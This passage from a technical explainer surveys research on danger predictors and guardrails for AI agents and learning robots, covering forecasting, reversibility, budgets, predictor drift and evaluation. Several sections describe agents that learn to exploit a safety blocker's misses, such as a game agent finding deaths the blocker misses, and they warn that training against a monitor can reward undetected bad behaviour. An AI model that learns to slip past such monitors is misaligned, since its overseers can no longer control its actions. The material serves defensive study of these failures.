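| SafePred, as published | 100% (44) | 35.0% |
| SafePred, recalculated | 100% (44) | 25.0% (11) |

SafePred's published success rate of 35.0% on the 44 long-term tasks can't be right, because that would be 15.4 tasks. It is the same as its success rate for all 100 tasks. SafePred completed 35 tasks overall and 24 (42.9%) of the other 56, which leaves 11 long-term tasks, only one more than the agent completed with no guardrail.

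The unguarded agent broke the rules in only three of the 44 tasks, which left little room for improvement in safety. With a general safety prompt, the agent also complied perfectly but completed only one task. Perfect compliance is therefore weak evidence of foresight, since it may only mean that the agent did very little.

The researchers also removed parts of SafePred to see which ones mattered. Without long-term prediction, the agent completed 10 of the 44 tasks and followed the rules in 41, the same as with no guardrail. Without short-term prediction, it completed 8 and followed the rules in 42. These differences of a few tasks are too small to show which kind of prediction helps more.

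Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests don't represent delayed or cumulative harm well. A language model judged whether each run broke the rules, and nobody waited to see whether a service failed afterwards. SafePred intervened before the hazard in only 25.8% of unsafe runs when *DreamGuard* tested it on the SafetyDrift data. DreamGuard had an advantage, though, because it was trained on runs from the same collection.

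### Forecasts up to six steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts separately from any guardrail. They gave seven language models the beginning of a recorded run and a proposed action, and had them predict whether a particular step would break a safety rule, counting the proposed action as the first step. The predictions went up to the sixth step in digital office work and the third in simulated household tasks.

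For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first step, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Recall is the share of risky steps that a model flags. It can fall without much effect on accuracy because most steps are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps are risky and a model raises no false alarms. If it flags 40 of the risky steps, its accuracy is 99%. If it flags only 10, it misses 80% of the risky steps, but its accuracy is still 96%.

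Recall declined unevenly. In the office tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's recall was lower at every later step than at the first, but it sometimes partly recovered from one step to the next. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the environments that agents work in, had fairly stable recall when it predicted each step directly. In the household tasks, some models' recall also recovered at later steps.

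Zhao and colleagues compared direct prediction with simulating the run one step at a time and found that neither was always better. At the sixth step, with the full safety rules available, simulation gave Qwen3.5-27B higher accuracy but lower recall than direct prediction, so choosing the method by accuracy would have meant missing more danger.

This test was stricter than a guardrail needs, because a model had to identify the exact step at which the agent would break a rule. If it predicted a leak at step 4 and the leak came at step 5, it was wrong about both steps, even though the warning would have been useful. The test was also too lenient, because it left out any step after the recording ended, so a model could do well without foreseeing anything that happened after the task.

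Better information about the next step doesn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasts with trial runs, in which the system carried out each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, safety adherence was 84.7 out of 100 with trial runs and 85.1 with forecasts. A trial run shows exactly what an action does immediately, but not what the agent will do next or which service will fail that night.

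### Training the forecast and the verdict together

A forecast can be mostly correct and still leave out the detail that matters for safety. JANUS, which Xiong and colleagues published before Zhao and colleagues' test, addresses this by training one model both to predict the future and to judge whether that future is safe. Other language models wrote simulated runs for the training data, including the results of every tool the agent used. GPT-5.5 then labelled 75,180 partial runs as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe and summarized what happened next in each.

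During training, the model writes several possible summaries of the future for each partial run and then gives several verdicts based on each summary. A verdict earns a reward mainly for matching the correct label. The reward for a summary is

(1 − λ) × similarity to the real continuation + λ × average reward of its verdicts

Here λ sets the balance between the two aims and is not the penalty strength discussed earlier. Suppose λ is 0.5, the value used in the main tests. A summary that is 80% similar to what happened but omits the leak might lead to verdicts with an average reward of 0.3, for a combined score of 0.55. A summary that is 60% similar but mentions the leak might lead to verdicts with an average reward of 0.9, for a combined score of 0.75. The model therefore learns to predict the events that matter for safety.

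With forecasting and judging trained together, attacks succeeded or agents acted unsafely in an average of 7.2% of cases across three sets of tests. The figure was 14.9% with no forecasting and 25.4% when the two were trained separately, so a forecast that isn't designed for the verdict can be worse than none. Giving the model a summary of the true future cut the figure only to 5.2%, so most of the remaining failures had some cause other than a poor forecast.

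Xiong and colleagues measured how early the model could detect danger by limiting how much of each run it received. The table shows the percentage of cases that ended in a successful attack or unsafe behaviour.

| Part of the run visible | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 16.6% | 28.8% | 84.2% | 43.2% |
| First 25% | 14.1% | 20.0% | 49.8% | 28.0% |
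| First 50% | 7.2% | 17.3% | 27.9% | 17.5% |
| First 75% | 6.2% | 15.0% | 15.1% | 12.1% |
| All | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |

When the model saw only the first quarter of a run, it achieved about 42% of the improvement it achieved with the whole run. This is good evidence that the model can predict some harm early, but more than half of the improvement depended on seeing later steps. On LPS-Bench, which tests whether computer-using agents plan safely over long tasks, half of the cases still ended badly when the model saw only the first quarter.

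Simulated runs could also help with unrecorded harm, because designers can extend them past where a real log would end. A simulated run could include the backup that fails the night after the agent changes Python, but only if the language model that writes the run has information about the backup's dependency on Python or the designers ask for such a failure.

### Predicting whether the agent can go back

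A predictor can estimate whether the agent will still be able to undo what it has done, rather than what will go wrong. It then only needs to predict that a change to the system Python will be hard to reverse, not which service will fail afterward.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a system that does this for simulated robots. A state counts as irreversible if the robot can't get back to its starting conditions without help, for example after it has knocked a cup off the table. Such a state differs from the irrecoverable states discussed earlier, from which catastrophe is certain, because the robot may be safe without the cup even though it can't continue its task.

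Labeling states for PAINT takes little human work because once a run enters an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible. A person therefore only has to find the step where the run becomes irreversible. Suppose a cup falls at step 613 of 1,000. The person first checks step 500, where the cup is still on the table, so the first 500 steps are all reversible. At step 750 the cup is on the floor, so every step from there on is irreversible. The person then checks step 625, halfway between 500 and 750, and keeps halving the gap until all 1,000 steps are labeled, which takes about ten checks.

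In a maze with trenches that the agent couldn't leave, this method needed about 3,260 checks to label 200,000 states. The agent also learned to request a reset when a classifier predicted that the agent was stuck, so nobody had to watch it constantly. In two tasks with a simulated robot arm, the agent needed 80 and 124 resets during training, or roughly one every 25,000 steps.

Reversibility has an advantage over late harm as a training label, because an expert can often judge it as soon as the agent acts, even if the log doesn't include the eventual failure. But the expert may not recognize that a change is hard to undo if the dependency is hidden. The labelling shortcut also fails if someone repairs the damage partway through a run, since a reversible state then follows an irreversible one.

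The classifier can be overcautious too. In the maze, it correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as stuck, including places the agent could easily leave. Xie and colleagues point out that this helped the agent by keeping it on the route. It would be a serious problem if the agent later had to reach a different goal. The classifier can also make the opposite error. If the agent first meets irreversible states late in training, the classifier may mistake them for reversible ones, so the agent doesn't ask for help until much later.

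Reversibility is also only a rough guide to harm. Sending a correct invoice is irreversible but harmless. A wrong price in an online shop is easy to correct, but customers may lose money before anyone notices.

### Budgets and fixed rules

A cumulative budget limits how much of something an agent may do in total. Suppose an agent may send at most 100 customer records outside the company each day, and each message it sends contains four. The first 25 messages pass, and the system stops the 26th. The system can do this without predicting anything, even though no single message looks unusual.

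Averages don't provide this protection. If every step has a risk score of 0.05, both of the averages that *DreamGuard* keeps will stay at or below 0.05 however long the run lasts. A running total would reach 1 after 20 steps. (The network's learned summary might still keep track of quantity, but nothing in the averages guarantees it.)

A budget works only for harm that designers can count. A limit of 100 records doesn't stop an agent from sending one record containing an administrator's password. The limit also fails if the count resets each session, or if several agents have separate budgets and together send far more than anyone intended.

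Fixed rules are even simpler. A company could require a person's approval before an agent permanently deletes data, publishes anything or changes software that the whole system uses. The last rule would stop the Python change without needing a forecast or any examples of failed backups. But it would also interrupt many harmless upgrades, and it depends on the person knowing what each upgrade might break.

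Rules can miss the same harm when it takes a different form. For example, an agent might change the system's Python through a script that the rule doesn't cover. Dhodapkar and Pishori's rules give every system command the same risk rating, so such a script gets the same rating as a harmless one.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by making more actions reversible. If every coding project has its own isolated copy of Python, an agent can change the version without affecting the rest of the system, and deleting the copy undoes the change. A delay before emails leave the company gives people time to cancel them. Neither measure helps once someone outside the company has read the data.

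## Why does the predictor get worse as the agent changes?

A danger predictor learns from records of how one agent behaved, so its errors grow as the agent's behavior changes. The labels still reflect the old agent's clumsiness, and the new agent reaches places the records don't cover. When the predictor blocks an action, it also loses the chance to learn what that action would have caused. An agent rewarded for an outcome the predictor is meant to block may also learn to act where the predictor makes mistakes.

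### Fear that outlasts the clumsiness

Suppose a hallway runs past the stairs. An untrained robot vacuum cleaner falls within 20 steps of entering it on 30% of visits, while a trained one falls on 0.1%. A predictor that learned from 10,000 visits by the untrained robot estimates the risk of a fall at 30%, which is 300 times too high for the trained robot.

Adding new records to the old ones corrects the estimate slowly. After 10,000 visits by the trained robot, the records contain 3,010 falls in 20,000 visits, or about 15%. The estimate drops below 1% only after the trained robot has visited about 322,000 times. If a penalty or veto keeps the robot away, those visits may never happen.

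Half-and-half training batches can keep the hallway's danger score too high for even longer. Lipton and colleagues keep every danger example so that the predictor doesn't forget them. Suppose the hallway makes up 30% of the danger buffer, which the untrained robot filled, and 10% of the safe buffer. Each buffer supplies half of every batch, so the hallway's score will be about 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. More safe visits can change only the hallway's share of the safe buffer. Even if that share reached 100%, the score would be 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. The odds correction described earlier removes most of this error, but only if designers keep updating the base rate as the robot improves.

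Records from a skilful agent cause the opposite error. If an expert driver passes 30 centimetres from a cliff edge every day without an accident, the predictor learns that the spot is safe. A later policy that drives faster may go over the edge there without any warning.

Scoring actions as well as states helps a veto, but it ties the predictor even more closely to the old agent. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which studies agents that learn from stored records, points out that action scores are meaningful only for the kinds of actions the recorded policy took. A score for states alone can rate any policy's runs, although it still reflects the old policy's skill. On a simulated hopping robot, action scores led to safety costs above the limit in two of three trials, while state scores kept the average cost within the limit. The paper calls this result suggestive, not conclusive.

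### States missing from the records

The theorem by Lipton and colleagues about errors in the fear model, mentioned earlier, compares an agent trained with a perfect fear model to one trained with a model learned from *N* examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss is at most a constant times

λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan) · (VC + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γ_plan)/(1 − γ_plan)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, γ is the true discount factor, and γ_plan is the discount factor the agent plans with, which may be smaller. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a type of classifier is by the size of the largest set of examples that classifiers of that type could label in every possible way. If the agent plans with the true discount factor, the second part is zero and the first becomes λ(VC + log(1/δ))/N, so ten times as many examples cut the limit to a tenth.

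The proof limits the fear model's error rate to at most 3,200 × (VC + log(1/δ))/N. The constant is so large that, for a classifier with a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million examples, the limit is about 3.2, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Designers therefore can't use the theorem to estimate how much error to expect.

The proof averages the fear model's errors over the states that the final agent visits, but training limits those errors only on states like those in the training examples. If an earlier agent supplied the examples, the final agent may visit different states.

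An appendix adds a term to the theorem for this difference. Let ω_t(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state *s* after update *t*, and let Δ be the sum of |ω_{t+1}(s) − ω_t(s)| over all states. The error on the new agent's states is at most the error on the old agent's states plus Δ. The appendix gives the extra term as λΔ/(1 − γ_plan). But the theorem's average multiplies every loss by 1 − γ, so this term should also be multiplied by 1 − γ, which makes it λΔ when the two discount factors are equal.

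Suppose the old robot spent all its time downstairs and the new one spends a fifth of its time upstairs. The downstairs share drops by 0.2 and the upstairs share rises by 0.2, so Δ is 0.4. With λ at 0.5, the extra term is 0.2 units of reward per step, out of a maximum of 1. Collecting more examples from the old robot doesn't reduce this term, because it doesn't depend on *N*. If the two robots visit entirely different places, Δ is 2 and the extra term alone reaches 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

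Lipton and colleagues expect Δ to shrink as the fear model stabilizes, but they don't prove it. A tiny change in the danger scores can make the agent take a completely different route. Suppose a detour reduces the robot's reward by 1.49 units, and the penalty for crossing a bridge drops from 1.50 to 1.48. The robot switches from the detour to the bridge, which changes nearly every state on its route. The agent may also change for reasons unrelated to fear, such as a new task.

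*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a failure of this kind in Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing game. The system first trains a safety policy, then a second policy to reach goals, and switches to the safety policy when the risk is high. In one run, the system switched before the mistake, but the safety policy still failed. The paper explains that the second policy heads for states that the safety policy seldom visited in its own training, and suggests training the safety policy further on those states.

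### Familiar dangers in new surroundings

Even an agent whose policy stays the same meets new states when its designers move it to a new environment. Kenton and colleagues tested whether agents could avoid a known danger in environments they had not seen. Their first environments were grids of 25 squares, with one square of lava and one goal. The agents trained on a limited number of maps and then had one attempt at each new map.

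After training on 1,000 maps, an ordinary DQN still walked into lava on some new ones. Adding a blocking classifier reduced these catastrophes, even with few training maps. But with more than 100 training maps, agents with a blocker reached the goal less often than ordinary ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have ended some episodes too early.

The second environment was a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues tried combining the choices of five separately trained agents, which had helped in the grids, and randomly switching off parts of the network. Neither method significantly reduced catastrophes. The researchers did not test a blocker in this environment.

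OATML, the Oxford group behind the study, notes that a jump can take about five steps to end in the lava, and that the agent can't change course in mid-air. The group suspects that combining agents made the problem worse by producing incoherent sequences of moves. For example, one agent's plan might determine the run-up and another's the jump.

The five agents were more useful as a warning system. Kenton and colleagues gave each state the score

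U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the average of the five agents' value estimates, σ is the spread between them, and α and β are weights. When the agents had trained on only ten levels, including σ made it easier to predict a catastrophe on the next step. The benefit shrank when the agents had trained on more levels or when the prediction covered ten steps. A warning one step before the lava usually comes in mid-air, when neither the agent nor a person can change where it lands.

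### Outcomes that a veto hides

A blocked action has no outcome that could show whether the alarm was correct. Learning theorists call this kind of problem apple tasting, because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to taste it. The learner sees the true answer only after making one of its two possible predictions, which for a veto is "safe".

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Apple Tasting* how missing answers affect the number of mistakes when some available rule would be right every time. If the learner always sees the answer, its expected number of mistakes over *T* decisions either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to *T*. With apple tasting, mistakes can also grow in proportion to √*T*. In that case, a hundred times as many decisions bring ten times as many mistakes, so the learner makes mistakes less often but never stops making them.

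Human labels, which Saunders and colleagues used, avoid part of this problem because a person can judge an action without seeing its outcome. But as the agent learns to avoid danger, it proposes fewer dangerous actions, and a person has to watch for longer to find each one. Saunders and colleagues estimate the total labelling time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

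In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations. The Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, so the labelling took a little over four hours. After about 200,000 frames of training, the agent attempted a catastrophe only about once every 100,000 observations. If the agent had been that careful from the start, teaching the Blocker the same simple rule would have taken about 110 days of non-stop labelling.

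A harder game would also take longer because the agent has to reach the dangers before anyone can label them. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching those frames would take a person at least a year.

One suggestion is to have the agent seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulator, which would make each hour of labelling more productive. Another is for the person to watch only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory. The system that calls the person must then catch every new kind of catastrophe, so it needs to be as reliable as the blocker it helps train.

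Designers of language-model agents face the same shortage. *LiSA* (2026) notes that most guardrails change little after release. Failures are rare, feedback comes from occasional user reports, and repeated retraining is often impractical.

### Retraining on data that the predictor has shaped

If designers do retrain the predictor, it may learn to score dangerous places as safe because its own vetoes prevented accidents there. Suppose a veto turns the robot back every time it reaches the landing above the stairs. The records show many visits and no falls, so a predictor retrained on them scores the landing as safe. The robot is then allowed to continue and falls, and the next predictor scores the landing as dangerous again.

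*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they are about. In one of its examples, a bank charges borrowers more interest if it predicts they are likely to default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. A successful veto has the opposite effect, because it prevents the predicted harm and so makes the prediction look false.

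They also give a small mathematical example that fits the robot on the landing. Let θ be a prediction between 0 and 1. If θ is at least ½, the outcome is 0, meaning the veto prevented a fall. If θ is lower, the outcome is 1, meaning the robot fell. If each retrained model predicts the latest outcome, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a model if

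ε < m/β

Here ε limits how much the data can change for a given change in the model, β limits how sharply the slope of the training loss (the measure of error) can change, and *m* (γ in the paper) is the minimum curvature of that loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/m. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to at most about a thousandth of its starting value.

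A veto breaks the condition because it allows an action that scores just below the threshold and blocks one that scores just above it. Two scores can be arbitrarily close and still lead to completely different outcomes, so no finite ε is large enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites an example from Wisconsin public schools, which gave extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumped at the cutoff.

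Farina and Perdomo prove that designers can still achieve stability by choosing at random among the models that a learning method has produced over time. The method must have "no regret", meaning that its average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The proof holds however strongly the predictions affect the data.

The robot can keep falling even when the predictions are stable. In the landing example, suppose each new model predicts the average of all past outcomes. The predictions will hover around ½, so the veto will be active in about half of the rounds and the robot will fall in the other half. This happens even though the average prediction matches the average outcome and no other fixed prediction would fit these records better.

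### Agents that benefit from the predictor's mistakes

A predictor's average error rate can understate how often it will fail once training rewards the agent for exploiting its errors. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to reach a forbidden reward and the predictor blocks 999 of them. An agent that tries them at random gets through about once in 1,000 attempts. If training rewards that success and penalizes the blocked attempts, the agent gradually learns to use the unblocked way almost every time. The miss rate rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%, although the predictor hasn't changed.

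Saunders and colleagues' early Road Runner blocker failed in a similar way after about 16 million frames. The agent could score more by dying and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the harder second level. Once it found a way of dying that the blocker missed, its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no blocker.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and then retrained the blocker. This cut the average death rate from one per 500 frames to one per 10,000. Some of the blocker's weakness therefore came from wrong labels, and correcting them didn't require new data.

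The Pong Blocker, by contrast, worked even on the agent that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. It also worked on agents with different network designs and on one that used a different learning method, and all of these agents could still master the game.

The type of danger probably explains the difference. In Pong, the paddle's height on the screen is enough to identify the danger, so a blocker has few unusual cases to miss. Road Runner has many ways to die, and they look different from one another. The Pong agents also had less reason to find the blocker's errors, since ordinary Pong gives no points for entering the zone. Even the agent that had learned to enter it did so in a modified game, which is a weaker test than millions of frames in which every miss by the blocker earns points.

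Training a language model against its own monitor carries the same risk, because the training can reward undetected bad behaviour as much as good behaviour.

### Old guardrails on new language models

Companies often replace the language model inside an agent but keep the same guardrail, and the new model may take more risks. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found that GPT-5.3 carried out unsafe tool calls at a rate of 16.8%, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.3's text scored as safer. The paper suggests that training for coding tasks made GPT-5.3 more likely to use tools in general. A guardrail that misses the same share of unsafe calls from both models would let through about twice as many after the upgrade.

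The best type of guardrail also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its lowest rate of unsafe calls, 2.4%, with a guardrail that evaluated only text. The rate was 6.8% with a guardrail that checked actions before they ran. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, checking text did little, and only checking actions reduced unsafe calls significantly.

Part of what a predictor learns carries over to other models. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a predictor on the actions and results in agents' runs to predict whether the agent will complete its task, not whether it will cause harm. They tested it on new tasks in customer service, tool use and medicine, with both the model that produced the training runs and other models. The table shows the probability that the predictor ranks a random successful run above a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance.

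| Runs used for training | Tested on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested on Qwen3-80B | Tested on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.861 |
| Both of the other models | 0.801 | 0.868 | 0.837 |

The average was 0.858 when the predictor had trained on runs from the same model and 0.795 when it had trained on runs from one other model. Training on runs from both of the other models raised it to 0.835, recovering nearly two-thirds of the loss. This suggests that designers who expect to upgrade the agent should train the predictor on runs from several models. But the predictor also received four labelled successes and four labelled failures for each new task, and designers of a danger predictor would seldom have four examples of the same catastrophe.

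The transfer may occur partly because the surrounding software limits what any model can do. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) maps which type of step can follow which in a set of customer-service tasks. A single map covered every step taken by four different language models, and features based on it helped predict failure across all four. Such a map leaves out details that can decide whether a step is harmful. Two agents may both delete a file after listing a folder, but one file may be temporary and the other the only copy of a contract.

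The direction of the transfer may matter too. *SkillSentry* (2026) collects warnings and advice from an agent's past runs and supplies them to the agent during later tasks. When the warnings came from a different language model in the same agent software, the agent kept 94.2% of the task success it achieved with warnings from its own model. Moving warnings from a stronger model to a weaker one brought larger gains than the reverse, but an upgrade usually moves them from a weaker model to a stronger one. The weaker models may have had more room to improve, and the test measured completed tasks, not prevented harm.

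Results for robots are similar. *ReAP* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts failures from camera images and proposed actions. Its designers trained and calibrated it on one policy, then used it unchanged on another, where it remained useful. The monitor is easy to move between policies because it doesn't use anything inside the policy's network. It also worked on unfamiliar tasks, but only modestly better than the best alternatives.

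A predictor can lose more accuracy when the kind of data changes more. *AgentDoG* (2026) found that existing safety classifiers did much worse than general-purpose language models at judging long runs in which agents used tools. The paper suggests this is partly because many of the classifiers had learned from single prompts and short conversations.

### Keeping the predictor up to date

The simplest remedy is to keep old examples of danger. This stops the predictor from forgetting them, but it also preserves labels from a less skilled agent. Designers could reduce this conflict by keeping the last moments before each catastrophe, which are dangerous for almost any policy, and gradually discarding the earlier steps. In a simulator, they could also restart the current agent from the old states and record what happens.

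Saunders and colleagues recommend several rounds of human labelling, so that each round covers the states the agent has newly reached. Correcting labels helped in their Road Runner experiment, but that didn't test this proposal because the corrected labels were for old frames.

Designers can check some cases at random to recover the outcomes that a veto hides. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does this for a classifier that predicts when an expert needs to check a labelling rule's output. The classifier's prediction can be verified only when the expert is consulted, so the system sometimes consults the expert even when the classifier predicts no need. Applying this method directly to a veto would mean carrying out some blocked actions, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real staircase.

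A reviewer can judge a blocked action without carrying it out. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a stronger language model reviews unlabelled cases from real use. It is given what the agent may do and what happened, but not the guardrail's decision, which could bias its review. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and check a sample of those where they agree, because both may have made the same mistake. This process recovers labels for whether an action was permitted, but it can't show what a blocked action would have done.

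Slower changes help as well. If designers limit how far the policy moves in each update, they keep Δ small and give the predictor time to learn from the new states. They can also limit how much the predictor changes each time it is retrained. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes doing this by adding a term to the training objective that prevents large jumps from one model to the next. The case for both measures is mainly mathematical, and neither helps when a company replaces an agent's entire language model at once. *DreamGuard*, which sets its thresholds on one collection of tasks and uses them unchanged on others, suggests a light recalibration with data from the new setting.

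Finally, a system can try to detect unfamiliar states and treat them as dangerous. UNISafe, the system in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, does this for robots that rely on a world model. In a toy example, a world model trained without examples of a car entering one of the forbidden areas predicted that the car would jump to a safe place instead. A safety filter that relied on this prediction would have let the real car drive into the forbidden area.

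UNISafe works in four steps:

1. Several small networks learn to predict the next state of the world model.
2. The system measures how much their predictions disagree, since disagreement suggests a lack of training data.
3. Conformal calibration on familiar runs sets a threshold that few such runs exceed.
4. The safety filter treats any prediction above the threshold as a failure, and steers the robot away from states where it could no longer avoid one.

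The researchers tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Safety filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
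| UNISafe with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter that considered only known failures, and it completed slightly more tasks safely. But it replaced five times as many actions and ran out of time more often. The cruder measure, which didn't separate a lack of data from ordinary randomness in the robot's movements, prevented a few more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

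The policy in the test had also produced the training runs, so these results are more about gaps in the training data than about a changing agent. As an agent moves further from its old behaviour, more of what it does will look unfamiliar, so a filter like this will intervene more often until someone retrains it. The detector can also miss danger in familiar places, because the world model's prediction may be wrong even when all the small networks agree.

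## How can one tell whether a danger predictor helps?

Testing whether a danger predictor helps requires letting it block an agent's actions, then comparing the results with those of the same agent with no guard and with a guard that blocks at random. A good score on recorded runs shows that the predictor can sort past actions into safe and dangerous ones, but not how the agent will respond to a block. That response determines whether the block prevents harm, wastes work or does both.

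### Replaying logs and letting the predictor act

In a replay test, researchers feed recorded runs to the predictor and compare its alarms with what happened. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner fell down the stairs at step 200. If the predictor raises an alarm at step 190, this counts as a success. In a live test, the predictor's veto would turn the robot round at step 190, and the recording doesn't show what would happen next. The robot might clean another room, return to the stairs by a route the predictor has never seen, or stand still until its battery runs out.

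Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. They trained a critic to predict whether a language-model agent would fail its task, which is different from predicting danger. On recorded runs, the critic rated a random step from a failing run as more likely to lead to failure than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. They then used its predictions to trigger interventions, either undoing the agent's last action or adding a warning. On questions that require facts from several documents, undoing actions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%, and that of another, Qwen-3-8B, from 57% to about 54%.

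Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that it rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

so intervening helps only if *p* is above d/(r + d). A log can supply *p*, but not *r* or *d*, because both depend on how the agent reacts.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a live pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to measure how often the agent fails, what share of failures the critic rescues and what share of successes it spoils. In their pilot on simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, and the critic rescued 12% of failures and spoiled 56% of successes. At those rates, the critic should help when more than 82% of tasks fail, and a larger test did find a small gain of 2.8 percentage points. But a pilot this size is a rough guide, because if each of the 50 tasks ran three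 times, the critic rescued 16 runs and spoiled nine, a difference that could easily be chance.

An evaluation of a danger predictor should give different weights to the catastrophes it prevents and the harmless tasks it spoils. For example, a predictor might prevent 90% of catastrophes when 1% of tasks would otherwise end in one. If a spoiled task is as bad as a catastrophe, this predictor does more harm than good once it spoils more than 0.9% of the other tasks. If a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a spoiled task, the limit rises to 91%.

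Replay remains useful because it takes little compute and gives every guard the same actions to judge. Researchers can also combine the two methods by restarting a recorded run just before the critical decision. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a confidential report to a consultant and wrongly says that management has approved it. The agent tries to share the file in one branch and first checks for approval in the other. Everything before that decision is identical, so any difference in the outcome comes from the decision or from chance.

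### Four measures on a small log

The following invented log covers ten tasks. Four end in harm, and the other six last 20 steps each. The five steps before each harm count as dangerous, and a person needs two steps' notice to stop the agent.

| Task | Harm at step | Alarms at steps | First warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 | 5 steps ahead |
| B | 12 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 4 steps ahead |
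| C | 18 | 17 | 1 step ahead |
| D | 15 | None | None |
| E | No harm | 3, 9 | – |
| F | No harm | 6 | – |
| G, H, I, J | No harm | None | – |

**Event recall** is the share of harms preceded by at least one warning. The predictor warned before three of the four harms, so its event recall is 75%. Its step recall is 50%, because it flagged 10 of the 20 dangerous steps. A predictor that raised a single alarm four steps before each harm would have a step recall of only 20% but an event recall of 100%, and would be far more useful. *Early Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2020), a study of medical warnings, prefers event recall because one correct warning before an event is enough.

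Repeated alarms within a task also distort precision. Ten of the 13 alarms are correct (77%), but only three of the five tasks with alarms end in harm (60%).

The first warning comes an average of 3.3 steps before the harm if one ignores the missed harm, and 2.5 steps if one counts it as zero, as *TriDrive* (2026) does in a study of driver monitoring. Neither average shows whether anyone had time to respond. Responding requires two steps' notice, and only the warnings in tasks A and B came that early, so 50% of the harms had a timely warning.

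A predictor can score much lower when only timely warnings count. *BATON* (2026) tested models that predict when control will pass between a driver and an automated driving system. With a limit of one false alarm per hour, one model predicted 28.1% of one type of handover, but only 12.4% at least three seconds ahead.

An early alarm may also be due to chance. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard with 847 text-matching rules on runs in which a coding agent did something unauthorized. The guard flagged 86% of these runs, but more than three-quarters of its alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. Only 23% came within three steps after the first violation began, about what random timing would achieve (24%).

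Felicia and colleagues give no credit for an alarm raised before the violation. That is reasonable for a detector, but a danger predictor is supposed to warn beforehand, so its best warnings would get no credit. A fairer test compares the run with a matching one in which the agent does the same task faithfully. If the guard is just as likely to raise an alarm at the same point in the faithful run, its alarm doesn't help predict which run will go wrong.

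**False alarms per task.** The predictor raised three false alarms in the 120 steps of the harmless tasks. That is only 2.5% of steps, but the alarms interrupted two of the six tasks.

**Safe success** is the share of tasks that the agent finishes without causing harm. Measuring it requires a live test. Suppose the guard now acts on its alarms. In task A, the agent revises its plan and finishes safely. In task B, it gives up. Tasks C and D still end in harm. The false alarm in E makes the agent give up, but in F the agent carries on and finishes. The agent can't do task J with or without a guard.

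| | Finished | No harm | Finished without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Guard | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Block everything | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The guard prevented two harms but did not increase safe success, because it rescued one task (A) and spoiled another (E). It may still be worth having if the harms are serious. The agent with no guard would score higher if only completion were measured.

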